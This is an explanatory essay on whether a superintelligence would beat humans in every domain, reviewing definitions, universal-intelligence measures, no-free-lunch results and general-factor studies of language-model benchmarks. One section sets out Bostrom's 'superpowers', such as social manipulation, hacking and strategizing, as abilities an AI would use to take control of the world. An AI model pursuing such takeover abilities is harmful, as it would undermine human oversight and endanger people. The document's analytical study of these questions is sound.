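# Whether a superintelligence would surpass humans in both scientific creativity and strategic foresight

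## The claim that a superintelligence would surpass humans at everything

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most later definitions are similar. People who use the word nearly always mean an artificial intelligence, though the definition also allows for a biological mind.

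Many people go further and suppose that such a system would beat humans on every measure of every cognitive ability. Scientific creativity and strategic foresight make a good test of this uniformity claim. Scientific creativity means producing ideas, problems, explanations or proofs that are new and valuable to a science, as when a mathematician finds an unexpected route to a theorem. Strategic foresight means judging uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they happen, and choosing present actions in light of their distant effects. A government exercises it when deciding today how high a sea wall the 2080s will need, decades before it can learn whether it chose well.

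### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to Bostrom's definition

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would do it better than people. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

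Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, but an intelligence explosion requires only one of them, designing machines. A machine that excelled at this but was hopeless at diplomacy could still start the explosion, so the argument for an explosion doesn't support the claim that the machine would surpass humans at everything. Good also considered the abilities of the computers of his day uneven. In a remark in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he said that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

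*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in "practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By the same reasoning, an entity far better than any person at physics may not qualify if it cannot converse.

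The 2014 definition replaced "practically every field" with "virtually all domains of interest". Both phrases allow exceptions. If there were a thousand domains of interest, a system could trail humans in a handful of them and still be a superintelligence. The claim that a superintelligence would surpass humans at everything therefore does not follow from Bostrom's definition. A writer could make the claim true by defining "superintelligence" to exclude any system that falls short of humans in some domain, but it would remain an open question whether a system with enormous gains in intelligence would ever meet that definition.

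Current descriptions of superintelligence vary considerably in strictness. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, speaks of "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which is the uniformity claim taken literally. An article in Asia Times by a signatory of the October 2025 statement against superintelligence research describes AI companies' goal as systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets a lower bar in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields".

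These definitions also differ over which humans the machine has to beat. Good and Bostrom had in mind the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps "virtually all tasks and domains" but requires the machine to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

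Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, use a finer scale for performance within a single domain:

- **Optimal:** no possible system could do better.
- **Strongly superhuman:** better than every human by a wide margin.
- **Weakly superhuman:** better than every human most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- **Par-human:** about as good as most people, ahead in some places and behind in others.
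- **Subhuman:** worse than most people.

On this scale, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain except those where its performance is optimal. The exception covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a careful child can always draw against any machine. The claim that a superintelligence would surpass humans at everything is therefore false if read literally, though the counterexample is trivial.

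People who use the scale add a condition for harder cases, where even a superintelligence would make mistakes. It might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human should be able to tell in advance whether its estimate is too high or too low. Likewise, no human should be able to think of a plan that would predictably serve its goals better than the one it chose. Under this version of the claim, the machine could be wrong and occasionally lose to a lucky human guess, but people could not have an advantage they know how to use. This is much easier to defend than the claim that it would be "better on every measure".

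### Where the two abilities sit among Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's book also breaks intelligence into parts. He thought that a score such as an IQ would reveal little about a very advanced machine, and that we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do. He instead listed six tasks and said that a system has a "superpower" if it excels sufficiently at one of them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

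| Superpower | Skills it draws on |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on enhancing minds |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, analysis that raises the odds of reaching a distant goal |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, persuasion |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies and the paths to them |
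| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money |

Strategizing is close to strategic foresight, since it includes forecasting and planning toward distant goals. Technology research overlaps with scientific creativity but is narrower. Bostrom chose tasks that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and a new theory of dark matter, for example, would not obviously help with that.

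Bostrom listed strategizing and technology research as separate superpowers and did not assume that they must arrive together. He expected a full-blown superintelligence to have all six superpowers, but he could conceive of a specialized engineering AI with the technology research superpower and no other skills. He added that such an AI might need broad abilities after all, because an engineer has to interpret what the client wants, foresee how a design will behave in the world and cope with unexpected faults. He also argued that a system with one superpower could use it to acquire the others.

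### Language models and the state of AI in December 2026

Most of today's evidence about machine abilities comes from large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the values to make the correct piece more probable. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as running a piece of code. Models trained this way have reached results that mathematicians had sought for generations. In November 2026, Anthropic's model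 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the newsletter thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

The same models have unexpected weaknesses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Noam Brown of OpenAI said that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise found that general-purpose systems can excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects. These examples show that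 a machine can surpass the best humans in one domain well before it surpasses ordinary humans in another, but they do not refute the uniformity claim, which concerns far more capable systems.

### The argument for uniformity

Why would anyone expect the unevenness to disappear? Neither Good nor Bostrom sets out an argument for uniformity step by step, but one can reconstruct it from premises that people commonly take for granted:

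1. Intelligence is one quantity, which different minds have in different amounts.
2. More of it raises performance in every cognitive domain.
3. In no domain are humans already near the ceiling.
4. Machines will have far more of it than any human.

Therefore machines will beat humans on every measure.

Let *g* be a system's intelligence and *p*(*d*) its performance in domain *d*. The claim that a superintelligence would surpass humans at everything follows if *p*(*d*) = *f*(*d*, *g*), where *f* rises with *g* up to the domain's ceiling and is the same for people and machines. Whoever has more *g* then does better in any domain where the other is still below the ceiling.

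Suppose instead that *p*(*d*) = *f*(*d*, *g*) + *s*(*d*), where *s*(*d*) stands for whatever else helps in that domain, such as long practice or private information. More intelligence still helps everywhere, consistent with the argument's second step, but a human with a large enough *s*(*d*) can win with a smaller *g*. The conclusion therefore holds only if the gain from extra intelligence outweighs every such advantage. This is why the argument assumes "far more" intelligence, and why ceilings matter so much, because where the ceiling is low, even a huge lead in *g* produces only a small lead in performance.

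David Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion seriously but questions the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's reasoning as a formal argument and notes that it presupposes that intelligence exists and can be compared across systems. He først accepts this for simplicity, then drops it and distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, from other capacities that people care about, such as the ability to do science. These other capacities explode only if they are correlated with the self-amplifying one, and Chalmers calls it a substantive question whether any given capacity is. He suggests that intelligence might correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with a capacity for wisdom. He adds that correlations that hold among humans may not hold among machines.

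Single numbers are still attractive because they are easy to compare and to write into rules. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with thresholds based partly on perplexity, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which is prudent, since a rule based on perplexity alone would work only if dangerous abilities rose in step as perplexity fell. The section "Whether machine intelligence is a single quantity"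 examines this premise.

Whether more intelligence improves performance at everything is an empirical question, and "Systems that surpass humans at one task and fail at another" reviews the general evidence. The parts on scientific creativity and strategic foresight then examine the same premise in those two domains, and "Whether creativity and foresight improve together" discusses whether one can improve quickly while the other lags. The next section, "What 'across all metrics' can mean", discusses the separate problem of what would count as beating humans "on every measure", since a system with a higher average could still do worse than humans on many measures.

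The premise about ceilings applies to particular domains. It is different from the idea that humans might already be about as intelligent as anything can be, which Chalmers mentions but finds little reason to accept. People could be nowhere near the limit of intelligence and still be at the limit of tic-tac-toe, or of guessing the toss of a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, but they also hold that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit every system. A limit can still be far above anything humans have reached, so the premise has to be checked domain by domain. "Limits that more intelligence cannot remove" covers this, and "Strategic foresight as prediction" covers forecasting in particular.

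The remaining premise, that machines will have far more intelligence than people, has the most direct support. Digital systems can take in several books in seconds, run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory and make exact copies of themselves, memories included. Genewein and colleagues observe that these advantages grow with computing power, while brains do not scale in the same way. Chalmers, though, treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a mind does not become more intelligent just by running faster. On his usage, much of the digital advantage is more thinking in less time, which may not amount to better thinking in every domain. The later parts mostly assume that machines will far exceed people in intelligence, since the uniformity claim is about what such machines would be able to do.

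## What "across all metrics" can mean

Suppose the best human score on each of four tests is 70, and a machine scores 99, 95, 90 and 60. The machine averages 86 and wins three of the four tests, but people still beat it on the last one, so whether it has surpassed humans depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that a typical "outperforms humans" definition doesn't settle such cases because it specifies no set of tests, no rule for combining scores and no condition for success. There are at least four ways to complete such a definition.

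| Reading | What the machine must do | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Do at least as well as humans on every measure and better on at least one | Fails, because of the 60 |
| Weighted average | Score higher overall once each measure counts according to its importance | Passes under most weightings |
| Majority | Win on more measures than it loses | Passes, three to one |
| Purpose | Win on the measures that matter for some particular use | Depends on the use |

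Only dominance comes close to the uniformity claim, and some definitions of superintelligence require it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves the term for an agent that outperforms teams of experts in every family of tasks in a fixed set, by a margin of, for example, two standard errors. An agent that scored 60 in one family where the experts scored 70 would not qualify.

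The four scores of 70 may also belong to four different people. Someone who scored 70 on the first test and 55 on the last loses to the machine on both. A machine can therefore beat nearly every individual, including most champions, on every test without beating the top human score on all of them.

### Averages, majorities and purposes

The machine's lead on the weighted average depends on how much the fourth test counts. The machine wins if that test carries less than two thirds of the total weight, and humans win if it carries more than about 74%, however the rest is divided. The machine therefore wins under a wide range of weightings, but a hospital choosing a system to watch over patients might well put three quarters of the weight on not missing an emergency.

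An ordinary average also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, examined how much this assumption matters, using the scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities. The arithmetic mean was 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%. The harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, was 0 because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The invented machine has no score that low, and its geometric and harmonic means are still about 84 and 83. Its moderate weakness barely affects most averages, so it falls behind humans only under a rule close to counting the weakest score alone.

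Averages also depend on how each test is scaled. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI benchmarks can indicate which model is better but not by how much. Suppose someone rescales the fourth test so that 60 stays 60 and 70 becomes 200. The ranking on that test stays the same, but the human average rises to 102.5, above the machine's 86. Such rescaling doesn't affect dominance or majority, which depend only on who is ahead on each test.

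Counting wins has a different defect. The Marquis de Condorcet described it for elections in 1785, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found it in AI benchmarks. They compared three language models on questions in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
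| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched. A circle needs at least three contestants, so a machine can still beat humans on most measures. But a newer machine that beats that one on most measures might still lose to humans on most. Speed and answer length are hardly tests of intelligence, and Gordienko and colleagues also prove that the circles vanish when the measures rank the models in sufficiently similar patterns. Their result is only a reason to distrust a tally of wins.

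*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) favors the purpose reading. It proposes that the field aim for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in human ability. This standard is easier to test than dominance, provided that someone lists the important things. It is also weaker, because a machine could meet it while remaining worse than people at everything not on the list.

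### Why "all" is so demanding

If a future machine had a 99% chance of beating humans on each of 100 independent measures, its chance of beating them on all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 measures, the chance would fall to about 0.004%. To have a 99% chance of winning on all 100, the machine would need a chance of about 99.99% on each.

If the same underlying ability drives several results, failures tend to occur together, so the machine is more likely to win on all 100 measures than it would be if the results were independent. Suppose the measures fall into ten groups, and the machine always wins or loses a whole group together. The probability of winning on all 100 is then 0.99^10, or about 90%. If all 100 results move together, it is 99%. If the machine's margins over humans instead follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of measures,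 it is about 77%. Scores on real AI benchmarks tend to rise together, as "Whether machine intelligence is a single quantity" discusses.

The chance of winning on all 100 measures can also fall below 37% if winning on one makes losing on another more likely. In the extreme case, the machine always fails on exactly one measure, chosen at random, so it has a 99% chance of winning on each measure but no chance of winning on all of them.

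Anyone can also invent a new metric, so a claim about "all metrics" needs either a fixed list or an argument that covers metrics nobody has thought of yet.

### An average over every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the longest list they could, namely every task that a computer could in principle simulate. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

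Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- Σ adds up the results over E, the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
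- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights.

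The formula is a weighted sum, so an agent can score higher than a rival overall and still lose to it in particular environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. If an agent earns nothing in the 30-bit environment and its rival earns the maximum of 1, the agent can make up the loss with an extra reward of one millionth in the 10-bit environment. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. An agent with a far higher Υ could still lose to it at chess.

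Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which being intelligent gets a player killed. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note only by saying yes. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes every time, but on the thirteenth note the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and live. They conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, so an intelligent player can sometimes lose to a less intelligent one.

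Even the highest possible Υ would not prevent such losses. The agent that attains it, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would have to learn about roads on Earth from scratch, while a purpose-built driving system starts with a good deal of that knowledge.

One could also count wins instead of averaging rewards. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats two agents as candidates in an election and the environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more reward in it. The winner may still lose in many environments.

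### No free lunch

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, worked out what happens if every problem counts equally. In their setting, a problem *f* gives each of finitely many candidate solutions one of finitely many costs. An algorithm picks a candidate, learns its cost, and uses everything it has learned to pick the next one, never choosing the same candidate twice. Let *d* be the sequence of costs it has found after *m* picks. Then, for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

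Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where P is the probability of finding that sequence and both sums run over all possible problems *f*. It follows that any score based on the costs found has the same average for both algorithms. A clever search does no better than a random one.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. Whatever a searcher finds in the first box, the second holds a coin in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does the third. Opening one box therefore gives no information about the others, so no search order is better than any other on average.

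If a superintelligence does better than a person on some of these problems, the person must do better on others by the same total amount. But each of the person's wins could be narrow. Wolpert and Macready note that one algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many.

The standard reply is that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that under a uniform draw, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well. Legg and Hutter give the same reply for their own measure, since it does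 not weight environments uniformly. Wolpert and Macready themselves accept that the problems people face are not uniformly distributed, but they insist that structure helps only an algorithm that fits it.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue that no system can be truly general. They also argue that a system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis agreed that any finite system needs some specialization, but said that brains are extremely general because they can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that because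 people have limited time and memory, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The argument from resources matters more to the uniformity claim than the no-free-lunch theorem does. The theorem applies to human brains as much as to machines, and the problems on which it guarantees that humans would win are mostly patternless ones that nobody will ever face. It is more realistic to expect a specialist to beat a generalist with equal resources. But a superintelligence would have far more resources than a human specialist, and it could write its own specialized programs, as human engineers did with Deep Blue.

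### Why no agent dominates another on every computable task

A superintelligence could not dominate humans even over just the computable environments in Legg and Hutter's measure, which leave out most of the patternless ones. One policy (a complete rule for how to act) dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments.

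The proof is short:

1. Take any policy, however foolish, and suppose that some rival dominates it.
2. At some point the two must act differently, or they would earn the same rewards everywhere. Find the first such point that matters for the rewards.
3. Construct an environment that leads both policies to this point, then pays the maximum reward forever to whoever takes the foolish policy's action and nothing to anyone who takes a different one.
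4. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs to the set. The foolish policy beats its rival there, so the rival does not dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments" because each one rewards a particular policy and punishes others. Excluding complicated environments does not help either, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of states.

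A superintelligence would therefore not dominate a human, or even a program that does nothing, across all computable environments. By the same proof, a human doesn't dominate the idle program either, despite being clearly more intelligent, so the result is no evidence of a special human strength. Since nothing can dominate on every possible task, a sensible claim about "all metrics" has to mean all the metrics on some restricted list.

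That list has to be drawn up with care, because ordinary life has milder, less contrived-looking versions of buddy environments. One example is a test of how closely an essay matches what a particular woman would have written, which gives her an obvious advantage. There may be good reasons to leave this test out, such as that it measures identity more than ability. But someone who leaves out all the tests that humans win, because humans win them, has made the uniformity claim true by definition.

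Weighting the environments instead of restricting them still involves a choice. Leike and Hutter also show that Υ depends on the reference computer used to measure complexity. With a suitable reference computer, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent machines. That may be right, and Leike and Hutter consider the computers in their own proofs unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed way to identify the natural ones.

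### Ceilings and measures that conflict

Even a short list of reasonable measures can include some, such as results at tic-tac-toe, on which a machine can at best tie with a careful person. Such measures rule out the claim that a machine would *beat* people on every measure, but not dominance, which requires only that it do "at least as well". Testers sometimes restore a gap by changing the test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that the best chess engines would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournaments start them from lopsided positions, and asks whether the engines are then still playing chess.

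Conflicting measures cause more trouble. Suppose judges score an answer for both brevity and completeness. The shortest possible answer is a blank page, which any human can submit. A machine that writes anything loses to that human on brevity, but if it submits a blank page, it loses on completeness to anyone who wrote something useful. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no single answer is best on both measures. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such limits, notes that when there are several criteria, often no option is best on all of them.

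Some conflicts between metrics are less obvious. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that one exists in image restoration, where a program tries to recover a clear picture from a damaged one. One metric is distortion, the difference between the restored picture and the original. The other is how closely the restored pictures statistically resemble natural images. Suppose a pixel was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing mid-grey always gives a squared error of 0.25. Guessing black or white at random is wrong half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. Grey is the more accurate guess, but if the originals contain only black and white, a grey pixel shows that the picture is a restoration. The proof covers any measure of distortion, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that track what a picture depicts.

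Some apparent conflicts between metrics are avoidable. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) found that supplying models with papers raised the quality but reduced the diversity of their research ideas in scientific applications, whereas the training method in *Structure Liberates* (2026) raised both.

Switching style on request would let a machine change the balance between objectives, but each answer would still be a compromise. Developers already build systems of this kind. *One Model for All* (2026) presents a language model that, after a single training run, lets users choose the balance between goals such as safety and creativity. The model in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes a weight for each objective and adjusts its answers to suit. The same paper explains that if every weight is above zero, the best answer for those weights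 cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

Switching works when each measure applies to a separate answer. The machine can submit a blank page when judged on brevity and a treatise when judged on completeness, and lose on neither. Switching fails when both measures apply to the same answer, or when a measure covers the machine's behaviour across many requests. For example, a machine that changes its verdict to suit whoever is asking can't also rank first for giving everyone the same verdict.

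A system has more room to switch between approaches in scientific creativity than in strategic foresight. It can write a cautious paper and a speculative one about the same question, and scientists can use both. Strategic foresight ends in a choice of what to do. A government can build only one sea wall on a given stretch of coast, and the cheapest wall is not the one that will hold back the worst flood. Even if the machine's plan is very good, a rival's proposal to build no wall will beat it on construction cost.

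## Whether machine intelligence is a single quantity

The argument for uniformity begins with the premise that intelligence is one quantity. Psychologists have debated this premise about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. To explain this he proposed a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for the largest share of the variation in scores across many tests. Since 2023 several groups have looked for a general factor in language models' scores on AI benchmarks, and most have found a strong one.

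### How a general factor comes out of test scores

Suppose five people take two tests, each with an average score of 60:

| Person | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Cal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dee | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Eve | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The correlation between the two test scores is 0.8, where 1 means the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

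Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, called the first component. It then finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many components as tests. Here the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each test, square everyone's distance from 60 and add up the squares. Each test gives 1,000, so the total variation is 2,000.
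2. The first component is (arithmetic + vocabulary)/√2, which ranks people by their average. Its squared distances from its own mean add up to 1,800, or 90% of the total.
3. The second component is (arithmetic − vocabulary)/√2. It accounts for the other 200, or 10%.

One number per person captures 90% of the variation. Yet Ann beats Ben at vocabulary and loses to him at arithmetic, and Dee and Eve split the two tests the same way. Eve beats Ann on both tests because the 30-point gap between their averages is larger than the differences in their relative strengths. When the general factor is strong, someone with a large overall lead is usually ahead on everything, but someone with a small lead may not be.

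The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, the share is 50% with two tests and 25% with four. Many studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test, including measurement error, and looks for dimensions that could explain the variation the tests share.

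A general factor in test scores need not reflect a single mental ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern of correlated test scores, which psychologists have replicated many times, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 36, which gives a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. All the tests would then correlate strongly even though no general ability exists.

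### What studies of language models found

Two early studies reached different answers on whether machine intelligence is a single quantity. One of them, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, which explained 33% of the variance, predicting the next piece of text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on predicting text. This is weak evidence against the premise that whatever improves a model improves it at everything. However, 29 models are few for such an analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same three factors.

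In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. A smaller factor covered knowledge and reading. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance, so models looked more one-dimensional than humans. Ilić and Gignac caution that their tests included no spatial tasks and that a narrower set of tests may inflate the general factor. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge.

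More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. But analysts have to choose a rule for how many factors to keep, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for AI, reports that the number of factors found depends on this rule as much as on the data.

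Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models. It found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test would. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are from models tested on several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. The index also has separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

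The index doesn't capture all the variation in the benchmark scores behind it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of those scores, in which the first component explained about half the variance and the second explained much less. Models high on the second component were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component was only borderline significant, meaning that it was barely larger than components found in random data of the same shape.

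### One ability, or many that developers raise together

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the improvements at once, and benchmark scores would look about the same as in a deep world.

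If the deep explanation is right, a superintelligence should develop scientific creativity and strategic foresight along with its other abilities. But if the contingent explanation is right, a system could become superhuman at whatever its developers worked on and stay mediocre at the rest, at least until someone, possibly the system itself, did the remaining work.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, but Epoch AI notes that such training could still improve models at other tasks. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they were not trained on and checking whether the results follow general capability. This would be hard for outsiders, who do not know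 what the training data contained.

The common factor might also reflect the size of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of question, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. A standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor that explained 72% of the tests' shared variance. Model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in the network, accounted for about 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size.

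This conclusion seems too strong. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between the tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of similar size, those that did better on one test still tended to do better on others. Kearns's preferred analysis included size as a cause of ability and rescaled the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve that they usually follow as models grow. It replaced the dominant factor with three factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling alone gave almost the same result, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling was mainly responsible for breaking up the dominant factor. The strength of a general factor therefore depends partly on how testers scale the scores. Even if the factor did follow size closely, larger networks might have more of a real general ability.

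### Whether the general factor is weakening

The relationship between abilities may also change as models improve. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and split them into periods. For four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the first component's share rose and then fell:

| Period | Models with complete scores | First component's share of variance |
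|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

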